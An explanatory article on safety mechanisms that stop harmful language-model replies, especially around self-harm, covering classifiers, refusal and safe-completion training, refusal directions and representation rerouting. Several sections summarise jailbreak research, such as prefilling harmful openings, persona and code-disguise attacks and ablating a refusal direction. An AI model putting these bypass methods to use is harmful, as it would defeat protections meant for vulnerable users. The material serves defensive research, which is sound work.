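# Safety circuit breakers for language models

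## Where a harmful reply can be stopped

A safety circuit breaker, in the broad sense, is any mechanism that detects and interrupts a harmful reply while a language model is producing it. The name comes from the household switch that cuts the current when a circuit overloads. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these mechanisms to stop replies that help with weapons or hacking, among other dangers. Replies that encourage or help a person to harm themselves are a harder case.

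Conversations about suicide make up a tiny share of chatbot use. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Families have brought lawsuits over suicides that they link to chatbots. According to a California State Assembly analysis, existing state law bars operators from letting a "companion chatbot" talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

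### How a chatbot writes a reply

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper on privacy leaks from language models, puts the step into a formula:

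$$x_{i+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_i$ are the tokens so far, $p_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers in the model that training has set. The sign $\sim$ means that the software draws the next token from that distribution. A 300-word reply takes several hundred draws, and no finished reply exists until the last one.

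Within each run, the model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers based on the tokens that came before. These lists are called the model's activations, or internal representations. They hold information about a word's meaning in context, so the activations for "shot" differ after "flu" and after "camera". Researchers can measure and alter activations, so a safeguard can act on a harmful reply before any of it becomes text.

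Long replies take time to produce, and chat apps usually show the text as the model writes it, a practice called streaming. In *Streaming responses*, a guide for software developers, OpenAI warns that partial replies may be harder to evaluate. OpenAI's own moderation scores for a reply arrive only after the model has finished writing.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma for systems that judge only complete replies. Such a system can display text immediately, but then the user has already seen the harmful part by the time the system withdraws it. It can instead hold every reply until the check is over, which delays every user, including the great majority whose replies are harmless. Withdrawal is an especially poor remedy for replies that encourage self-harm, because it doesn't undo the effect on a person in crisis who has already read them.

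### The path of one message

Suppose a user types, "Everyone might be better off if I went away for good." This example of an indirect sign of suicide risk is adapted from the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

Developers apply the earliest safeguard during training, long before a user sends a message. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. It decides what counts as appropriate partly from human feedback and partly from data it generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character. The effects of such training carry over to every app that uses the model.

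When the user sends a message, the app combines it with the earlier conversation and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives first. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude.ai, for example, includes guidance on sensitive conversations. A classifier, which is a separate and usually much smaller model, can score the incoming text at this stage. The app may then block the message, pass it on, or send it to a different model. OpenAI has rerouted some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer.

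Next, the model processes the text and produces activations. A developer can attach a probe, a very small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of words. Alternatively, the developer can change the model beforehand so that activations that would have led to a harmful reply no longer do.

Once the reply begins to appear, a classifier can check the text piece by piece or all at once. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who build on Claude, describes three ways a request can fail. The input may fail an initial check, in which case the developer gets an error code. The model may decline in ordinary prose. Or a classifier may detect a policy violation while the reply is streaming and end it there, which can leave the user with a fragment such as "Hello..". In that last case, the developer has to remove or reword the offending turn, or clear the conversation,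 because continuing without doing so produces more refusals.

The app around the model is another place to intervene. On Claude.ai, a classifier scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it finds them, the app shows a banner with a helpline and other ways to reach a person, and the conversation continues. This detector is similar to the one that cuts off a streaming reply, but it triggers a much milder action. A developer has to choose the action separately from the detector. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in.

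*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, groups these measures into a model layer and a product layer, and adds a policy layer. The policy layer consists of the company's decisions about what its systems should detect and when a case should go to a person. These decisions don't stop a reply by themselves, but the training data and the classifiers depend on them.

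"Circuit breaker" also has a narrower meaning. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used the term for a way of retraining a model called representation rerouting. It pushes the activations behind harmful replies away from their original direction, so that the reply breaks down as the model starts to write it. Zou and colleagues offered rerouting as an alternative to refusal training and to filters on incoming and outgoing text. In their view, refusal training leaves the harmful internal states intact for anyone who gets past the refusal, and filters are cumbersome and often still vulnerable. In the broad sense, a filter that ends a reply halfway is as much a circuit breaker as rerouting is. Refusal training fits the broad sense less well, because it mostly keeps a harmful reply from starting.

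### What counts as a harmful reply

All of these devices need a definition of what to stop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, gives a fairly exact one in its codebook. It covers any message in which the chatbot gives the user methods, instructions or encouragement that would enable self-harm or suicide, even if the user has not mentioned a plan. In the codebook's example, the chatbot uses grandiose metaphor to urge the user towards a "release" and never names suicide, so a filter that looked for alarming words could easily miss it.

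OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibits the model from acting to "encourage or enable" self-harm, and "enable" includes helping with preparation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user describes a run of personal misfortune and then asks where to buy an ordinary household item, a question that would be innocent on its own. In that context, OpenAI wants the model to address the person's safety without answering the question, and it classes a reply that offers sympathy and then names shops as a violation.

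Much talk about suicide falls outside the definition. The codebook excludes discussion of self-harm that does not concern the user, figures of speech, and advice that reduces risk without enabling harm. By that standard, a chatbot can listen to someone in despair, explain how prevention works, talk with the bereaved, or help someone write about their own recovery. Most fiction is harmless too, but a story can contain usable instructions or be about the user under another name. Anthropic accordingly classes requests for fiction and research as ambiguous test cases, along with indirect expressions of distress, but treats questions about suicide prevention research as benign.

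Commercial classifiers draw the lines somewhat differently. In its guide to its moderation models, OpenAI lists three separate categories:

- content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm;
- content in which the speaker expresses an intention to self-harm, or says that they are doing it;
- content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it.

The first category is broad enough to include a scene in a novel, and the second will mostly flag users who need an answer. OpenAI also cautions that a refusal or a careful, supportive reply can trigger a flag because it discusses the subject. It tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. An app that blocked everything that was flagged would suppress some of the replies that a person in crisis most needs to see.

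### Why this case differs from weapons or hacking

When someone asks for help with a weapon, the likely victims are other people, and a refusal does little harm to the person asking. OpenAI's rule for illicit behaviour is simply that the model should refuse if the user signals illicit intent. When someone asks for self-harm instructions, the user may be the person in danger, so the model has to keep talking while still withholding the instructions. OpenAI says that in mental health discussions the model "should never change or quit the conversation". Its examples of violations include opening with a disclaimer that the model isn't a qualified therapist and giving a hotline number, cheerfully reminding the user how much there is to live for, and trying to change the subject. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot may cause harm by cutting off a user in crisis.

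A user may decline a chatbot's referral to a helpline and keep talking. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply, and the scripted user then declined it. Some chatbots dropped the recommendation at once, while others repeated it through ten refusals. Nepal and colleagues do not claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, and they found no existing law or framework that specifies it.

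Intent is also much harder to read in conversations about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that clinicians judge suicide risk from many signals together, including explicit statements and indirect signs such as feeling like a burden or feeling cut off from other people. The strongest predictors are past attempts and self-harm, but most AI systems have no access to that history. Risk can also change within a single conversation, so a judgement that was right ten messages ago may be wrong now.

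Experts with far more information than a chatbot struggle with this too. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who reckoned that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable. If developers train or test a classifier on judgements like these, some of its apparent errors will be cases on which experts would disagree.

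### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier typically produces a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags any case that scores above a threshold the developer picks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

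This example assumes that 500 of a million messages, or 0.05%, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, in line with OpenAI's estimate. The error rates below are invented for illustration, and "harmful" here means a message with such signs.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Risky messages caught | 450 | 350 |
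| Risky messages missed | 50 | 150 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,995 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 4% | about 26% |

About 24 out of 25 alarms at the lower threshold are false, even with a false positive rate of 1%, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The higher threshold removes most of the false alarms but triples the number of people the system misses. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier scored its severity too low, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

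The right setting depends on what the alarm does. Showing nearly ten thousand unnecessary helpline banners in a million messages may be acceptable in order to find another hundred people at risk. Ending that many conversations unnecessarily would be much harder to defend, especially as some of those users would be grieving, recovering, or asking how to help a friend.

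## Training the model to refuse or to answer safely

Safety training adjusts the model's parameters, the $\theta$ in the next-token formula, so that the model is less likely to generate a harmful reply.

### Refusal training step by step

Developers start from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token from a vast amount of text and has no particular habit of refusing. They first train it on example replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a harmful request $x$ with a reply $r$ that declines it. Training makes that reply more probable one token at a time, by minimising a quantity that Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write as

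$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(r_{t+1} \mid x, r_{:t})\right]$$

Here $r_{:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the reply and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples. The logarithm of a probability close to 1 is close to 0, so a token that already has a high probability under the model adds almost nothing to the sum. Training therefore acts mostly on tokens to which the model gives a low probability.

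Examples of good replies don't teach the model which replies to avoid, so developers also collect pairs of replies to the same request and ask people, or another AI model, which one is better. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on these pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead uses the comparisons to train a reward model that can score any reply. The language model then writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

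Safety examples are usually a small part of the training data. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained on 12,260 pairs of general replies and 1,367 pairs about safety. When they tried equal proportions, the model became much less helpful and not meaningfully safer. Developers therefore have to hope that a modest number of examples, mostly in English, will generalize to every language and phrasing users try.

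OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to train o1 and o3, its reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The developers put the written safety policy into the prompt and tell a model to consult it before answering. A second model, acting as judge, discards examples with unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

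This training still taught the model either to comply or to refuse, and its choice depended heavily on how innocent the request sounded. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic compound. It answered in full the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter.

### Safe completions

OpenAI adopted safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method judges the model's reply, whereas refusal training mainly judged the intent behind the request. The example replies now teach the model to answer directly when the request is harmless, to give a high-level answer without usable detail when the subject is restricted, and to refuse with a brief reason and constructive alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

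Most of the change is in the reinforcement learning. One reward model gives each reply a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with 0 for a severe or definite violation and intermediate values for minor ones. Another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply can get a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by indirectly serving the user's well-being and underlying goals with a clear explanation and relevant alternatives.

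Suppose a user asks how thieves get into modern cars. OpenAI's policy permits an overview of commonly known methods but not a working procedure. The scores in this example are invented.

| Reply | Safety $s$ | Helpfulness $h$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overview, with advice on protecting a car | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Complete working procedure | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

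Adding the scores would have given the working procedure 1.0, nearly as much as the flat refusal's 1.1. Multiplying them eliminates the reward for any seriously unsafe reply, however useful, but protects less against small violations. A slightly unsafe reply, with $s = 0.8$ and $h = 1.0$, would earn 0.8, more than the safe overview, so a lot depends on how steeply the safety score falls as a reply becomes more specific.

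Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. In a controlled comparison, they trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on plainly benign or malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

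GPT-5's reasoning model was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, although the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time.

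The reward seems well suited to conversations about self-harm, because a reply that withholds instructions but responds to the person's distress can earn a high score for indirect help, which a flat refusal can't. But the test topics that Yuan and colleagues name are illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, so their results don't measure how well the method works with someone in crisis, where a good reply depends on more than leaving out dangerous detail. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still keeps the boundary between requests a model should refuse and those it should answer, but tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

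### What the training changes inside the model

Researchers can treat a model's activations as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the direction that corresponds to some property, they average the activations for prompts that have it, average them for prompts that lack it, and subtract:

$$v = \text{normalize}\left(\bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is an average activation at a chosen layer and token, and normalising scales the result to length 1. Adding $v$ to the model's activations strengthens the property, which lets researchers test whether the direction affects what the model writes.

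Safety training appears to teach a model to refuse without teaching it much about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 through successive stages of training. The directions that represent moral content had settled by the end of the initial training on text, and safety training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest forerunner in the base model, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, so later training had largely created it.

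Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests to see what drove refusals. About three-quarters of the input that drove them lay outside the moral representations, and the part inside was a narrow signal of harm. If this holds widely, a model could represent a situation as dangerous and still not refuse, because the signal that triggers refusals is absent. The result may not generalize, since the full causal test covered only OLMo-3, and in a smaller check, refusals by a Llama model drew on much broader moral content.

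*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests once researchers remove one direction from their activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues questioned the common assumption that this direction also represents harmfulness. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting marks after the request. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

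To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though the same push makes the model refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless. It can also comply with one that it represents as harmful, which Zhao and colleagues found in some successful jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

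In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the attention heads that connect a model's recognition of sensitive content to its refusal. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one token to another. In the model Qwen3-8B, a signal that the content is sensitive forms at layers 15 and 16. A head at layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, responds to this signal, and heads in later layers amplify the gate's output, pushing the model towards refusal. Disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Two other models had a similar arrangement in different places.

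Refusal depends on many components at once, though, so the gate is not a simple on-off switch. The gate's measured effect in Qwen3-8B was about 1%, and disabling it alone in Phi-4-mini left all 30 test refusals intact. Frank's experiments covered only political censorship and harmful requests, so they don't establish how a model moves from signs of distress to a supportive reply.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's harm and refusal signals under three kinds of jailbreak. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. Yet in the first 32 tokens of the reply, the harm signal was strong for the persona and rewording jailbreaks and moderate for the code jailbreak, so the model kept writing even though it represented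 the text as harmful.

Chua and colleagues turned this into a training method. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how strongly the activations point in the harm and refusal directions. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty includes

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

which falls to zero only when both signals reach a chosen level $m$. For harmless prompts, the penalty discourages both signals. Chua and colleagues apply it to the prompt and to the start of the reply, so that harm which shows up only during writing can still lead to a refusal. Across four jailbreaks, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, with no increase in over-refusal. Representation rerouting also trains on activations, but it aims to make the harmful reply break down.

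### Why the first few tokens matter so much

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for why a reply that starts badly tends to continue badly. They compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from, using 330 harmful instructions that each came with a harmful answer. At each position $k$ in the answer, they measured how far training had moved the model's probabilities for the next token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

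$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. If the two models assign the same probabilities, $D_k$ is 0. Suppose only two openings were possible, and the trained model gave 90% to "I cannot" and 10% to "Sure", while the base model did the reverse. Then $D_k$ would be $0.8 \ln 9$, or about 1.76.

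In both the Llama-2 and Gemma models, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Training had made the models very unlikely to begin a harmful answer but had hardly changed what they would write once one was under way. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can bring it to zero by reducing only the first factor:

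$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

The model looks perfectly safe in an ordinary test, yet it will finish the harmful answer if anything gets it past the first token.

Two further tests support this account. Qi and colleagues started the replies of a Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, with the words "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, so most of the apparent safety came from the opening words. They then gave the safety-trained Llama-2 chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With the first 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

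Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that begins with harmful instructions and then stops to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises it for what would come next.

Lyu and colleagues add a mathematical reason. Once a reply has begun with a refusal, the base model already assigns high probability to the rest of the refusal, so training has little to correct at the later tokens. They prove that if the model assigns the expected next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the rate at which training can change the probabilities at that position is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is $0.2C$. In their measurements, the probability rose sharply after the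 first few tokens but remained far from 1. At a probability of 0.5, the bound is $C$, which implies no slowdown, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had also attributed shallow safety training to learning signals that concentrate on early tokens.

Models newer than those Qi and colleagues tested have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

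In all these tests a researcher wrote the harmful opening. A person in crisis wouldn't do that, but the finding may still matter for them. Supportive replies don't open with "I cannot", so if training works mainly by making the model say those words, it may do little to stop a warm, well-meant reply from gradually agreeing with someone's hopelessness. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

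### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' own remedy was to train the model on 256 recovery examples of a kind that people don't normally write. Each contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. During training, they kept between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful beginning half the time and left it out otherwise. They also trained on ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

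After this training, the Llama-2 chat model continued a five-token harmful opening in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%, and a 40-token opening in 4.5%, down from 57.0%. It also became more resistant to attacks it hadn't been trained on. One such attack, which adds computer-generated text to the request, succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's replies beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%.

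The protection from recovery training seems to fade as the harmful text gets longer, and it is easy to undo by accident. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a Gemma model trained this way. When given 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the original model. Fifty steps of further training on ordinary instructions cut its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

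The order of training can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly this suppressed each token of an unsafe reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard preference training.

A model can also learn to retract an unsafe reply. Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained models to produce a special marker when their reply had become unsafe. The software then discards the reply up to that point, and the model starts again. On 1,033 harmful prompts, the share of unsafe replies fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

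After supervised fine-tuning on example replies alone, the Llama model used the reset marker in only 0.2% of its replies to the test prompts. Preference training, which rewarded well-timed resets and penalised needless ones, raised this to 49.9%, though some of those resets discarded a safe beginning. On these prompts, users would have waited about a second longer on average for the first usable text, and the system produced about 12% less usable text in the same time.

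Starting again from scratch is wasteful when one sentence in a long reply is at fault. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, trained models to name the kind of violation and state how many tokens to delete, then carry on from there. Another model acts as critic and sets the reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe reply without backtracking | +1.0 |
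| Deletes a real violation and continues safely and usefully | +1.0 |
| Deletes a real violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1.0 |

A clean reply and a successful correction earn the same reward, so the model's only incentive to avoid the mistake altogether is the risk that the correction fails. This weak incentive matters little if the app holds back the latest tokens in a small buffer, as Sel and colleagues propose, but it matters more if the app shows each token immediately.

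In one test, Sel and colleagues inserted harmful text into the middle of a reply. The attack succeeded 68% to 81% of the time against five ordinary chat models and 3% to 7% of the time after the full training. Most of the improvement seems to come from the example replies, because the attack succeeded 3% to 6% of the time against models trained only on those.

In conversations about self-harm, what the model says after an interruption matters as much as the interruption. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples end in a refusal, which would be a poor reply to someone in crisis. Deleting one harmful sentence and continuing a supportive reply would follow OpenAI's rules much more closely, but Sel and colleagues report no results for such conversations. Recovery over a whole conversation is a separate problem, which Anthropic has tested with real conversations.

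Reasoning models can go wrong before the visible reply begins. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, trained such models on their own mistakes. A monitoring model labels the reasoning token by token. When it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the software saves the text up to the first one. The model later restarts from that point and earns a reward only if it reaches a safe answer. The saved failures change as the model improves, so it keeps practising on errors it still makes. The researchers report that training on only 3,000 prompts made the models more resistant to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

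### Asking for a fresh judgement mid-reply

If refusal training acts mainly at the start of a reply, software can recreate that start partway through. Chat models receive a short marker at the start of their turn, and they learned to refuse immediately after it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues insert this marker again while the model is writing, for example after every 100 tokens. The model then writes up to 20 tokens on a separate branch that the user doesn't see. If the branch contains a refusal, the software ends the reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the branch and the reply continues.

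This requires no extra training. On the Gemma model with 500 tokens of harmful text, the refusal rate rose from almost zero to between 79% and 94%, compared with 47% to 61% for recovery training. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to above 95% under the same conditions. The method can only bring out a tendency that the model already has, and it did less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a version of DeepSeek. A few harmful tokens can also reach the user between checks. A variant that uses a probe to read the activations at the marker, without writing any test tokens, did better.

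*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) checks the reply more often, at a random 20% of generation steps. The original model writes the reply, and a version with extra safety training assesses the text so far. If the score crosses the threshold, generation stops and a fixed refusal replaces the reply. Checking during generation worked substantially better than checking only the finished text.

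*ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that safety training concentrates on the opening of a reply and tries to use this. It trains the model to write an explicit safety decision before each reply, and strengthens both the decision and its link to the text that follows.

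## Representation rerouting, the method called circuit breakers

Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes a harmful reply break down, usually into nonsense. It does not rely on the model's ability to decline, as refusal training and most mid-reply checks do.

People can ask for the same harmful reply in countless ways, and a defence trained on known attacks often misses new ones. The replies vary less than the requests. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model passes through similar internal states when it writes a given kind of harmful text, whatever the prompt, so the training data only has to cover the replies. An attacker also has to keep control of the model throughout a long reply, which gives the defence many chances to interrupt the attack.

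### Two sets of examples

The first set of training examples, called the circuit breaker set, contains harmful requests and harmful replies. Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety restrictions write these across a wide range of categories, and discarded any that closely resembled their test questions. The second, the retain set, contains examples of behaviour that should stay the same, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous, the latter from a public test called XSTest.

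Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, so its training data needed two adjustments. Zou and colleagues removed the user's request from harmful examples and kept only the reply, because the request might have triggered the model's refusal process instead of the harmful process they wanted to disable. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training wouldn't damage the model's ability to refuse. With both adjustments, six attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on average. Leaving out the first raised the rate to 5.8%, while leaving out the second lowered it to 0.6% but made the model less capable.

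### The two losses

Training uses two copies of the model. One is frozen and provides the original activations. The other has a small adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large parameter matrix. Training changes only the adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 16 contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

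Both copies process the same harmful example $x_s$, and the rerouting loss compares the directions of their activations:

$$L_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\right), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so training stops pushing the new activation away from the old one once the cosine between them reaches 0, which means they are perpendicular.

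For an example $x_r$ from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations, which training tries to keep small:

$$L_r = \|h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\|_2$$

The total is a weighted sum whose weights change at each step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps:

$$L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, with $\alpha = 10$ for Llama-3 and $\alpha = 5$ for Mistral. For Llama-3, the weight on the rerouting loss falls from about 9.97 at the first step to 5 at the last, while the weight on the retain loss rises from about 0.03 to 5.

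Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the frozen copy's activation for some harmful text is (3, 4):

| New activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the adapter has so far turned the harmful activation only to (4, 3) and has shifted a harmless one from (2, 1) to (2, 2), a distance of 1. With the first step's weights, the total loss is 9.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 1, or about 9.60, and the damage to harmless text accounts for only 0.3% of it. With the last step's weights, the total is 5 × 0.96 + 5 × 1, or 9.80, and the same damage accounts for about half. Training therefore concentrates on breaking harmful replies at first and puts more weight on preserving harmless ones as it goes on.

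The adapter changes layers 0 to 20, and the rerouting loss compares activations at layers 10 and 20. A full training run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

To check whether the training had worked, Zou and colleagues gave the rerouted Llama-3 the first words of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards, its activations had turned sharply away from the original direction before it wrote any words of its own. In a test on Mistral that disguised a key word, the change came only after the model had started writing. Zou and colleagues describe this later change as common under attack, with the model beginning a harmful reply and then producing meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous.

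### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, without any attack and with nine kinds of attack. The results are now mainly of historical interest because both models are small and old by current standards.

| | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, average of ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
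| Without an attack | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| With a harmful opening supplied | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| With requests reworded by another model | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Conversation score, out of 10 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Knowledge and reasoning score | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| False refusals on ordinary chats | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

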